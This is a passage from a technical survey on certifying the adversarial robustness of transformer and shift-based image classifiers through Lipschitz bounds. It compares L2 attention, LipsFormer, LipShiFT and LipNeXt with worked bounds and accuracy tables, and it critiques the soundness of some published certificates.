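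Yudin and colleagues also measured the trained network's slope at each test image, excluding the patch embedding. JaSMin lowered the slope considerably, while SpecFormer's penalty hardly changed the average. These measurements cover only single points, and a certificate would need a bound on the slope throughout the neighborhood of the image, where both the tokens and the attention map can change. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity guarantees one exists, but they do not compute it. Such a bound would also have to account for the layer normalizations, which JaSMin leaves in place.

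## Attention and normalization rebuilt to be bounded

LoFAST and JaSMin keep the softmax over inner products and try to measure or reduce its sensitivity. Other researchers have changed the formula so that its slope is bounded across all inputs. One way is to reduce the attention weight on distant tokens, and another is to limit how far apart the averaged vectors can be.

### Scores from distances

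Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement in the same paper that proved dot-product attention unbounded. Their L2 attention scores a pair of tokens by the distance between query and key. If W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and k is the width of the head, the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i W_Q - x_j W_K\|^2}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

A distant token now gets exponentially little attention weight, so its distance has little effect on the derivative. For the same tokens 0, a and −a, with every weight equal to 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is 1.42 at a = 1, peaks at about 1.65 near a = 1.35, and falls to 1.00 at a = 10. With dot-product attention, it was 67 at a = 10.

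The upper bound exists only if the query and key matrices are the same. Suppose the query weight is 2, the key weight is 1 and the tokens are a, 3a and 3a. The first token's query is then 2a, and the three keys are a, 3a and 3a, all at distance a from it. The three attention weights stay at 1/3 however large a becomes, and the derivative is 1/3 + 8a²/3, or 267 at a = 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the derivative is also unbounded for every other full-rank key matrix that differs from the query matrix. When the matrices are the same, each token's query is at distance zero from its own key, so a token far from all the others attends almost entirely to itself. However, no token can then give another more weight than it gives itself.

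L2 attention also multiplies the averaged tokens by an extra matrix, W_Q times its own transpose divided by √k. This puts the output in the same units as the scores, and the proof needs it. Let y_j be token j in those units and P_ij the attention weight. Kim and colleagues show that

$$\sum_j P_{ij}\,\|y_j - y_i\|^2 \le c, \qquad \text{where } c\,e^{c+1} = n - 1$$

and n is the number of tokens. For 196 tokens, c is 3.13. The worst arrangement puts all the other tokens at a squared distance of c + 1 = 4.13 from token i. If they were closer, they would add too little distance to the sum, and if they were further away, they would have too little weight. As n grows, c increases slightly more slowly than log n.

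For one head whose weight matrices all have spectral norm 1, the resulting l2 bound on the layer, without its residual connection, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{k}}\,(4c + 1).$$

With k = 64, the bound is 10.2 for 64 tokens and 23.7 for 196. Luo and colleagues point out that it depends on the number of tokens but not on their length. With the same query, key and value matrices, Castin and colleagues' formula gives about 4,700 for dot-product attention on 196 tokens of length 27.7. A factor of eight in L2 attention's advantage comes from the extra matrix, which shrinks the output as well as the bound.

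### Six layers of L2 attention

A factor of 10 or 24 per layer still becomes large when multiplied across several layers. Suppose a network has six L2 attention layers with ordinary residual connections, and everything else is 1-Lipschitz. By the 1 + K rule, each attention layer contributes a factor of 11.2 or 24.7.

| Tokens | Bound for one layer | Bound for six residual layers | Radius certified by a margin of 1.5 |
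|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (8 × 8 patches) | 10.2 | 2.0 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 196 (14 × 14 patches) | 23.7 | 225 million | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Certifying the usual radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 400,000 with 64 tokens and 45 million with 196. Feed-forward blocks with residual connections would raise both margins.

A better proof might lower the constant in the bound, but it probably could not remove the growth with n. For the l∞ distance, the bound of Kim and colleagues grows roughly as log n. They tested it on a layer with one head and one feature per token, using gradient ascent from 50 random starting points to search for the steepest inputs for n between 100 and 1,000. The steepest slopes they found stayed below the bound but grew at about the same rate.

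To measure how much these changes reduce accuracy, Kim and colleagues trained language models to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Replacing inner products with distances hardly changed the test loss. Tying the query and key matrices raised it slightly, and adding parameters to compensate did not help. The third change divided each attention layer by its l∞ bound. The table gives the best test loss with a fixed learning rate (lower is better).

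| Attention | 2 layers | 6 layers | 10 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.021 | 1.025 | – |
| L2, tied matrices | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.019 | 1.027 |
| L2, tied and divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.072 | 1.029 |

Dot-product attention failed to train with more than ten layers. Dividing by the bound made each layer weaker, but adding layers could recover most of the lost performance.

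That remedy suited the experiment's goal of invertibility. If a branch f always shrinks distances, the sum x + f(x) can be undone exactly, no matter how many such layers are stacked. But extra layers weaken certification, because each residual layer can still nearly double an l∞ distance. Over 16 layers, the distance could grow by a factor of up to 65,536 from attention alone.

### Orthogonal matrices and the softmax

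Xu, Li and colleagues aimed directly at certificates in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023), a submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their method, one-Lipschitz self-attention (OLSA), starts by making every linear map in the attention layer orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, whereas a matrix divided by its spectral norm can shrink some directions more than others.

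Orthogonal matrices alone can't bound dot-product attention. In the three-token example, every weight is 1, a one-by-one orthogonal matrix, and the slope still grows with a². OLSA therefore also bounds the softmax. Xu and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of each softmax element, then combine these bounds in a weighted sum to bound the whole layer. The certificate then needs only the class scores and the Lipschitz constant, as in the margin rule.

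Xu and colleagues tested OLSA on language tasks. With three-layer transformers, OLSA certified an l2 radius in word-embedding space of 1.733 on Yelp reviews and 0.979 on SST, a benchmark of sentiment in film reviews. The best earlier method reached 0.061 and 0.110. When they trained OLSA as a classifier on top of the pretrained language model BERT, the certified radius on QQP, a benchmark for recognizing duplicate questions, rose from 0.071 to 0.368.

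The comparison with earlier methods is fair because the distances are in the same space. But a distance of 1.733 has no equivalent in pixels, because word embeddings have a learned, arbitrary scale, whereas color values have a fixed range. An attacker who edits text also replaces whole words, which makes an embedding jump rather than move slightly in an arbitrary direction. The results still suggest that attention built for certification can give much larger radii than earlier methods, and Xu and colleagues report that the advantage was greatest in models with several layers.

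### LipsFormer and normalization without division

Qi and colleagues replaced almost every part of the vision transformer in LipsFormer, with the aim of making it train reliably. Their substitute for layer normalization, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean from each token's d numbers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

$$\text{CN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{d}{d-1}\left(x - \text{mean}(x)\right) + \beta.$$

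Here γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is a projection, which never increases distances, so with γ = 1 the layer's Lipschitz constant is d/(d − 1). For d = 768, this is 1.0013, and 25 such layers in a row multiply distances by at most 1.03. The corresponding product for ViT-Base's 25 layer normalizations was 10⁷⁵. The learned scales can increase the constant during training, but limiting their size would prevent that.

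What CenterNorm gives up is layer normalization's control over the length of the tokens, so the attention layer has to cope with long ones.

LipsFormer does this with scaled cosine attention. It divides each query, key and value by its own length, with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. For a query, this gives

$$q_i = \frac{x_i W_Q}{\sqrt{\|x_i W_Q\|^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The layer computes attention weights by applying a softmax to τ times the inner products of queries and keys, then multiplies the weighted average of the values by ν. Both τ and ν are either fixed or learned. Whatever the norms of the tokens, the scores stay between −τ and τ, and each value vector has norm at most 1.

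The slope of cosine attention is bounded, but the bound can be very large because the sensitivity has moved from long tokens to short ones. When a query is close to zero, dividing by its length magnifies small changes by up to 1/√ε. In the three-token example with τ = ν = 1, the slope approaches 1/√ε as a grows. For ε = 10⁻⁶, that limit is 1,000, compared with 67 for dot-product attention at a = 10.

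Qi and colleagues prove an l2 bound for one head of

$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}\left(\tau n(n-1)\|W_K\| + \tau(n-1)\|W_Q\| + n\|W_V\|\right).$$

The first term grows with the square of the number of tokens, much faster than the bound for L2 attention. With 196 tokens and everything else set to 1, including ε, the bound is about 77,000. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it is about 77 million. The bound may be loose, but the proof gives no smaller constant for this layer.

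### Smaller residual branches

Cosine attention still sits inside a residual block, where the 1 + K rule applies. LipsFormer multiplies the branch by a small learned weight α, so the block computes x + αf(x). (In the actual model, α is a vector with one weight per feature.) If there are M blocks, α = 1/M and no branch has a Lipschitz constant above κ, the bound for all of them is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{M}\right)^M \le e^{\kappa}.$$

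The bound therefore no longer grows without limit as layers are added. For the 24 residual connections of ViT-Base with κ = 1, it would be at most 2.72 instead of 16.8 million. Setting α = 1/6 in the six layers of L2 attention above would reduce the bound from 2.0 million to about 390 for 64 tokens, and from 225 million to about 14,600 for 196 tokens. A certificate at 36/255 would still need a margin of 78 for 64 tokens and 2,900 for 196.

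The bound proved for cosine attention gives a κ too large for e^κ to be useful. LipsFormer follows the design of Swin Transformer, which restricts attention to small windows, typically of 49 tokens. Even at that size, with ε and the other constants equal to 1, κ is about 4,900 and e^κ has more than 2,000 digits.

The trained networks don't follow the theorem's choice of α either. The smallest LipsFormer based on CSwin, a variant of Swin, has 25 blocks, so α would have to be at most 0.04. Qi and colleagues initialized α at larger values and got the best accuracy with 0.2, while training diverged at 0.4. After initialization, α changes freely during training.

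The last component, spectral initialization, divides each matrix in the convolutions and feed-forward blocks by its spectral norm before training begins. These layers start out 1-Lipschitz, but nothing keeps them so after the first update. Qi and colleagues note that constraining certain scaling parameters could enforce the limits throughout training. Their ImageNet experiments examine accuracy and stability, and they report no certified accuracy.

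In those experiments, LipsFormer trained without the usual gradual rise in the learning rate. Its smallest CSwin version classified 83.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 82.7% for the original CSwin of similar size. The largest reached 84.6%, against 84.2%. Qi and colleagues traced the gains to individual components by changing one at a time in shorter runs of the smallest model.

| Version, trained for 100 passes | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
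|---|---|
| Complete LipsFormer | 81.6 |
| L2 attention instead of cosine attention | 81.3 |
| Dot-product attention | Diverged |
| No normalization | 80.3 |
| Layer normalization | Did not converge |
| Xavier initialization, a standard method | 81.6 |
| No convolutions | 80.7 |

The convolutions that LipsFormer adds to each block contributed 0.9 points, so the comparison with CSwin doesn't isolate the effect of bounded attention. Spectral initialization made no difference to accuracy. L2 attention and cosine attention both trained to good accuracy on a large image benchmark, so a bounded formula doesn't in itself make a classifier worse. But the training didn't keep the bound small, so these experiments don't measure how much a small bound would reduce accuracy.

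### Attention as a step downhill

Scaling down a residual branch limits the 1 + K rule without removing the 1. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output from the token instead of adding it. They also use a single matrix A for both the scores and the values. A token x that attends to the tokens y₁, …, yₙ, called the context, becomes

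$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta \sum_j p_j\,A y_j, \qquad p_j \propto e^{\langle x,\,A y_j\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product and η ≥ 0 is a step size.

The sum is the gradient, with respect to x, of the logarithm of the average of the exponentials, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Because the function is convex, or bowl-shaped, the step doesn't move two points farther apart unless it is so long that they overshoot.

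With the context fixed, the layer's matrix of derivatives with respect to x is I − ηC, where I is the identity and C is the covariance of the vectors Ay_j under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and M², where M is the greatest length that Ay can have for any permitted token y. If η is at most 2/M², the eigenvalues of I − ηC lie between −1 and 1, so the layer, including its residual connection, is 1-Lipschitz in x.

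In the three-token example with A = 1 and a = 10, M² is 100, so η can be at most 0.02. The variance at x = 0 is 66.7, so the slope there with η = 0.02 is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7 = −0.33. The variance that makes ordinary attention sensitive now reduces the slope, provided the step is short enough.

This guarantee holds only on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, and the permitted step size η depends on that set. For tokens of length up to 27.7 and a matrix A with spectral norm 1, η can be at most 0.0026, and attention can move a token by no more than 0.07. Shrinking A would allow longer steps but would also flatten the scores and make attention less selective.

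The fixed context is a more serious restriction for an image classifier, because a change to the image can alter every token, and each token is part of the context for the others. Furuya and colleagues bound the influence of the context separately. They prove that the output moves at most C₁ times as far as the context does in Wasserstein-1 distance, for some finite C₁ that depends on the permitted set. For two sets of n tokens, this distance is the smallest average distance the tokens must move to turn one set into the other.

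The two guarantees are easy to combine. If the n tokens together move by a Euclidean distance r, they move by at most r/√n on average. Each output token then moves by at most the distance its own input moved plus C₁r/√n, so all the outputs together move by at most (1 + C₁)r. This bound does not depend on the number of tokens, but it again has the form 1 + K, and the theorem gives no value for C₁.

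### What a bounded transformer can represent

Furuya and colleagues' main result is that networks with a shared matrix, a minus sign and a limited step are still expressive in one sense. They can approximate any scalar-valued function on a compact set that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context. The approximation can be within any chosen tolerance everywhere on the set, and the network obeys the same two Lipschitz limits. Its feed-forward layers are also gradient steps, which earlier work had shown to be 1-Lipschitz, and it may first map the tokens to a larger number of features.

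The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating functions. The theorem requires the class of networks to have two properties. First, the class must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its networks. Second, for any two inputs and any two output values that the Lipschitz limits allow, some network in the class must produce those values at those inputs. Furuya and colleagues get the first property by running two networks side by side inside a larger one. A single attention layer can't do this in general, but they show that two in succession can.

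The theorem doesn't estimate how large the network must be or establish whether training would find it. The first and last linear maps have no limit on their norms, so a network assembled from these parts may exceed the Lipschitz limits. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists within those limits. It also covers only a single output, whereas a ten-class classifier has ten. Furuya and colleagues explain that their argument doesn't extend directly to several outputs because vectors have no natural maximum or minimum.

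They also note that, in practice, the set of tokens that reaches each layer is hard to estimate, and the largest length M on that set may be hard to certify. The paper contains no experiments, so the accuracy of this form of attention on images is unknown.

Furuya and colleagues describe a related design from an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*. The design also starts from convex functions but uses proximal maps. A proximal map moves a point to the one that best balances a low function value against closeness to the starting point. For a convex function, this map is 1-Lipschitz for any step size, so there is no need to know M. But computing it generally requires solving a small optimization problem, whereas the explicit step is a formula.

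### Bounded attention for other purposes

Several other designs limit attention without aiming at certificates. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, by Ye, Ma and colleagues, uses a Lipschitz-regularized transformer to make predictions less overconfident. *ROAD* (2026), a method for one-step distillation, combines cosine attention, a limited temperature τ and scaled residual branches, much as LipsFormer does. ROAD's bound applies to one part of the network, for tokens in a given convex set and a fixed text prompt. At the start of training, the residual scaling keeps this bound below a constant that doesn't depend on depth.

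*Orthogonal Self-Attention* makes the attention matrix orthogonal to make transformers without residual connections or normalization easier to train. It computes this matrix as the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative) built from the queries and keys. Mixing tokens with an orthogonal matrix preserves all distances between inputs only if the matrix is fixed, and this one changes with the image. With two tokens, the matrix is a rotation, and a small change in its angle moves the output by that change times the combined length of the tokens. Orthogonality therefore removes the stretching that occurs with fixed weights but does not remove the effect of changing weights, which is the part that grows without limit in dot-product attention.

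### A finite bound, a small bound and a useful certificate

Dividing a network's class scores by any finite Lipschitz bound makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but it doesn't change the certified radii, because the margins shrink by the same factor. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of only 0.20 to certify a radius of 36/255, but the network of six L2 layers with 196 tokens would need a margin of 45 million before rescaling to have a margin of 0.20 afterward.

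Dividing each attention branch by its own bound changes the network, because the residual path keeps its full size. If each of the six L2 branches is divided by 23.7 and then weighted by α = 1/6, the bound for the whole stack falls to 2.5, and a margin of 0.50 is enough for a certificate at 36/255. But attention then contributes very little. When all the tokens are the same, each branch adds a vector less than a thousandth as long as the token. Later layers could amplify this contribution, but the amplification would count toward the Lipschitz bound.

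For certificates to be useful, the margin must therefore be large relative to the bound on many images, while attention still contributes to the prediction. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins can give certificates that are correct but close to zero. Losses such as GloRo and EMMA are meant to prevent this, but none of the experiments on L2 attention or LipsFormer described here used them, and gradient-step attention has not been tested experimentally. Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. *LipNeXt* also reports that attention lacks straightforward Lipschitz control, and its certified network does not use attention.

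## Fixed mixing in place of attention

A vision transformer alternates between mixing information across patches and processing each patch separately. If the mixing weights are the same for every image, the spectral norm of the mixing step bounds its Lipschitz constant, as it does for a convolution. Some certified classifiers therefore keep the alternating layout but replace attention with fixed mixing.

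### A constant table of weights

The most direct replacement for attention is the spatial MLP, which Hu and colleagues took from ResMLP, an earlier image classifier without attention. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of linear layers and activations.) For n tokens, training learns one n × n matrix A, and the layer computes

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Fixed mixing replaces the softmax weights in attention with a matrix A that is the same for every image. The layer therefore stretches distances by at most ‖A‖, however large the token vectors are. Training can keep ‖A‖ at 1 for any number of tokens.

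In exchange, the layer can no longer weight patches by relevance. The top-left patch receives the same share of the central patch whether the center shows a dog's head or grass. The matrix also works for only a set number of patches, so a larger image requires a new matrix.

### The linear residual block

An ordinary feed-forward block adds its input to the output of a small nonlinear network, so its bound follows the 1 + K rule. Hu and colleagues replace that network with a single matrix W, as in their convolutional LiResNet, and apply the activation after the sum. The block is then

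$$x + Wx = (I + W)x,$$

and its Lipschitz constant before the activation is exactly ‖I + W‖. This is never more than 1 + ‖W‖, and the two are equal only if W stretches some vector by the full factor ‖W‖ without changing its direction. If W rotates every vector by a quarter turn, for example, the exact factor is √2 instead of 2, and over 12 blocks the product is 64 instead of 4,096.

Under the 1 + K rule, the bound reaches 1 only if the branch is switched off. With a linear branch and the exact calculation, training can instead choose W = Q − I for any orthogonal matrix Q, which gives the block a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 even though the branch may have a norm of up to 2.

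A linear branch is less expressive than a nonlinear one, so the network relies on having enough activations between blocks. A small transformer that combined a spatial MLP with the linear residual block certified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, more than the other transformer variants that Hu and colleagues tried but less than LiResNet.

### LipShiFT and the channel shift

ShiftViT goes further and replaces attention with an operation that has no weights. In *A Vision Transformer without Attention*, Gosthipaty, Raha and Singh (2022) present a minimal version of ShiftViT and remark that many researchers credit the success of vision transformers to attention alone and seldom consider the other parts.

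The tokens are arranged on a grid, and each has the same number of features, or channels. The shift moves a few channels of every token one place to the left, a few to the right, a few up and a few down, and leaves the rest where they are. Each token then holds some features from its four neighbors, and the next layer combines them with the token's own features. Moving numbers to new places doesn't change the distance between two inputs, and discarding those pushed over the edge can't increase it, so the shift is 1-Lipschitz. However, one shift reaches only adjacent patches, so distant patches can influence each other only after many layers.

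Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, rebuilt ShiftViT so that all its other parts have small, computable Lipschitz constants too.

| Part of ShiftViT | Replacement in LipShiFT | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | CenterNorm, from LipsFormer | No division by a standard deviation |
| GELU | MinMax | Constant falls from about 1.12 to 1 |
| Nonlinear feed-forward block | Linear convolution with a shortcut | ‖I + W‖ replaces 1 + K |
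| Adaptive average pooling | Average pooling with a set window | Constant can be computed for the known input size |
| Linear classification head | Head with normalized class weights | No class can gain from a long weight vector |

LipShiFT has 28 blocks, so a factor of 1.12 in each would multiply the bound by 24. MinMax takes pairs of numbers and puts the larger first, so 3 and 5 become 5 and 3. It never increases the distance between two inputs, and unlike ReLU it doesn't set half of its inputs to zero, so gradients keep their size during backpropagation.

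For CenterNorm, Menon and colleagues use the largest learned scale, max |γ|, as the Lipschitz constant. This is correct for the formula in their paper, which omits the factor d/(d − 1) in the original formula.

They train with the EMMA loss and raise the training radius from zero to 36/255 over the first two thirds of the run, whereas Hu and colleagues raised it to twice the test radius. The main models have 49 million parameters. The table gives their results in percent at an l2 radius of 36/255.

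| Benchmark | Clean | Certified | Attacked (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 73.6 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 44.5 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 |

Menon and colleagues used five million images from a diffusion model for each CIFAR benchmark, with three generated images for every real one in each batch. This added about two percentage points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz constant more than doubled, from 192 to 427. Certified accuracy rose only because the margins grew even more, so the Lipschitz constant alone is a poor measure of robustness.

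These are weak results for a network of this size. A LiResNet with the same number of parameters, trained with generated images, certified 70.0% of CIFAR-10. A LiResNet with 5 million parameters, trained without generated images, certified 64.4% of CIFAR-10, 36.3% of CIFAR-100 and 29.0% of Tiny ImageNet, more on all three than LipShiFT trained without generated images.

Menon and colleagues also trained versions with 21, 60, 109 and 195 million parameters for 800 passes through the data. Certified accuracy rose with size. The two smaller versions converged after about 500 passes, but the two larger ones had not converged after 800, so the study may understate the accuracy they can reach.

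The closest competitor to LipShiFT in Menon and colleagues' comparison is *CertViT*, which lowers the Lipschitz bound of a pretrained transformer. They list its certified accuracy as 33.1% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet, far below LipShiFT's. On Tiny ImageNet, LipShiFT's certified accuracy is 25.8 points higher, and its network has about half the 91 million parameters they list for CertViT.

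### A dropout factor in the certificate

A more serious problem with LipShiFT's own figures is that Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 − p when they compute certificates. Here p is the dropout rate, the fraction of a layer's outputs randomly set to zero at each training step. They scale the bound this way to compensate for dropout's regularization during training.

However, dropout is inactive in the deployed network. PyTorch, which the paper uses, scales the surviving values by 1/(1 − p) during training and passes every value through unchanged at test time. The test-time operation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so nothing in the deployed network justifies the smaller bound.

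An older form of dropout leaves the surviving activations unscaled during training and multiplies all activations by 1 − p at test time. This layer would shrink distances, but inside a residual block it would shrink only the residual branch's output. The block would compute x + (1 − p)Wx, whose Lipschitz constant is generally larger than (1 − p)‖I + W‖. A factor of 1 − p for the whole network would still need a separate argument.

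As the paper describes it, the certificate is not sound for the deployed network. If the rest of the bound is correct, the proved radius is 1 − p times the stated one. With p = 0.1, a certificate for 36/255 covers only 32.4/255, and with p = 0.6 it covers only 14.4/255. Menon and colleagues don't give the dropout rate of their main models, so the corrected radius for the 63.2% is unknown.

Menon and colleagues saw this effect when they trained the 21-million-parameter version with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.6. Certified accuracy rose with the dropout rate, but clean accuracy was lowest at the highest rate. They attribute the gain in certified accuracy to the factor in the bound, so the networks with more dropout need not have been any more stable.

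The AutoAttack results are consistent with the reported figures, since attacked accuracy is higher than certified accuracy in every row. But on CIFAR-10 the gap is only 1.8 points without generated images and 1.3 with them, versus 4.2 for the strongest convolutional network in the same comparison. A small gap could mean that the bound is very tight or that it is too low. LipShiFT may well be robust on nearly 63.2% of the images at 36/255, but the published calculation doesn't prove it. Repeating the calculation without the factor would settle this and requires no new training.

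### LipNeXt: shifts between rotations

*LipNeXt* (2026) also uses shifts, but builds the network so that there is almost nothing left to bound. Let X hold the tokens, arranged on a grid with C channels each. One block computes

$$Z = \sigma\left(M R^\top S\left(R(X + p)\right) + b\right).$$

The block first adds p, a learned number for each position, which gives later layers information about where a patch is. The orthogonal matrix R then rotates the channels of every token. S shifts one sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. The transpose of R undoes the rotation, and a second orthogonal matrix M rotates the channels again. Finally, the block adds a bias b and applies the activation σ.

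Adding p or b moves all inputs equally, so it preserves the distances between them, as do rotations and shifts. The activation is the only step that can change these distances, and it can only reduce them. The block therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 1 without any norm estimation, and the product of the blocks' bounds does not grow with depth.

The rotation R matters because it varies which features move. Without it, every block would shift the same channels. The middle part of the block can also be written as

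$$R^\top S(RX) = X + R^\top (S - I)RX,$$

which is a linear residual block. The branch has a norm of 2 if the grid has an even number of positions along each side, so the 1 + K rule would give a factor of 3 for each block. The true factor is 1.

The activation takes the absolute value of the first 75% of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Applied to 50% of the channels, it is equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation. For example, rotating the pair (3, 5) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 5.66), taking the absolute value of the first number gives (1.41, 5.66), and rotating back gives (5, 3). Since the network learns its own rotations, it can express MinMax when useful. Raising the share of channels from 50% to 75% increased certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 73.2%.

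### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

After an ordinary gradient step, R and M would no longer be orthogonal. Most earlier methods train unconstrained parameters and compute an orthogonal matrix from them at every pass through the network, which is slow for large matrices. LipNeXt trains the orthogonal matrices directly. The optimizer removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, which leaves a skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and then multiplies the current matrix by exp(Δ). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation, so the result is still orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe these methods as enforcing the constraint in the optimizer, so that the network needs no special layers.

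Computing a matrix exponential is expensive, but large networks train with small steps, and for a small Δ a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses

$$\exp(\Delta) \approx I + \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2$$

when the norm of Δ is below 0.05, adds a third or fourth power for larger steps, and computes the full exponential only for norms of 1 or more.

The short series is only approximately a rotation. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives I + Δ⁴/4 instead of I, so each step stretches some vectors by less than one part in a million. These errors can add up over thousands of steps, and stretching can invalidate a certificate. The optimizer therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. A second stabilizing method, which periodically goes back several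 steps and repeats only half of their combined movement, added 0.8 points.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format with a rounding error of up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier. The certifier computed exactly, but the certificates failed because the network itself rounded. Someone who controls the weights can cause false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The same work presents an efficient method that accounts for rounding and loses relatively few certificates. These results don't show that LipNeXt's certificates are wrong, but a deployed version would need a check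 that accounts for rounding.

### Why the mixing is a shift

The natural alternative to a shift is a depthwise convolution, which slides a separate small grid of weights over each channel. *LipNeXt* argues that this offers no extra freedom, because a depthwise convolution preserves all distances only if each grid has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution is then a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

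The reason is easiest to see on a single line of positions with its ends joined into a ring. To preserve distances, the filter must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. Suppose it has three weights, a, b and c, and the ring has at least five positions. A copy shifted by two places overlaps the original only where a meets c, so ac must be 0, which means at least one of the outer weights is 0. If two neighboring weights remain, shifting the copy by one place makes them overlap in a single product, which must also be 0. That leaves one weight, which must be 1 or −1 to preserve length. The same argument works for larger filters and in two dimensions, as long as the filter is small compared with the grid.

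The published theorem omits that last condition, and its proof contains a gap. The proof shows that the squares of the weights sum to 1 and the weights sum to 1 or −1. It then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as if equality must hold, which would make all the nonzero weights equal. But on a ring of three positions, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve every distance, and all three are nonzero. The error doesn't matter in practice for small filters on the grids that image classifiers use.

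Preserving distances exactly also requires circular padding, in which features that leave one edge of the grid reappear at the opposite edge. This mixes patches from opposite sides of the image, which seems undesirable. Without the learned position numbers p, circular padding certified 72.1% of CIFAR-10, slightly less than the 72.4% certified when zeros filled the gap instead. *LipNeXt* explains that the zeros mark the edge, which gives the network information about position. The numbers p supply that information directly, and with them circular padding certified 73.2% and zero padding 72.6%.

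Some exchange between patches is essential, as certified accuracy fell to 53.6% with no shift. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then kept a feature in its original place.

After the last block, the network must reduce the grid to one vector. Averaging a channel over 256 positions shrinks every difference by a factor of at least 16, which wastes much of the margin. LipNeXt instead takes the square root of the sum of each channel's squared values over all positions. This L2 pooling preserves the overall length of the features. It is also 1-Lipschitz, because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them.

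### Better at the same size, and better with size

The strongest convolutional rival is BRONet, by Lai and colleagues. LipNeXt beats it on all three small benchmarks, but the largest LipNeXt in that comparison has almost four times as many parameters. A smaller version makes it possible to separate the effect of the design from that of size. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at 36/255, without generated images.

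| Benchmark | BRONet, 68–75 million | LipNeXt, 64 million | LipNeXt, 256 million | Gain at similar size | Further gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 29.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement at this radius comes from scale, and clean accuracy at similar size is nearly identical (81.5% for LipNeXt and 81.6% for BRONet). The gain of 0.6 points amounts to 60 test images, and *LipNeXt* does not report variation across repeated runs. The two networks also use different loss functions and optimizers, so even the gain at similar size can't be attributed to the shift alone.

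The pattern reverses at larger radii. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 59.2% of CIFAR-10 at 72/255 and 45.9% at 108/255, 2.0 and 3.4 points more than BRONet. Quadrupling the size lowers these figures to 58.8% and 43.3%. AOL, an older convolutional network, still leads at 108/255 with 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

Scaling further on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the larger networks overfit the 50,000 training images. Generated images helped, and with them a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet, with 68 million parameters, reached 87.2% and 78.3%. No LipNeXt of BRONet's size has been trained on generated images, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from design and how much from scale.

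The same is true of ImageNet, where LipNeXt is far larger than any earlier certified network of its kind. These figures are for a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

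When neither model is trained with generated images, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's. It leads the BRONet trained with generated images by half a point and has about 23 times as many parameters. Generated images might also help LipNeXt, but its ImageNet experiments didn't use them.

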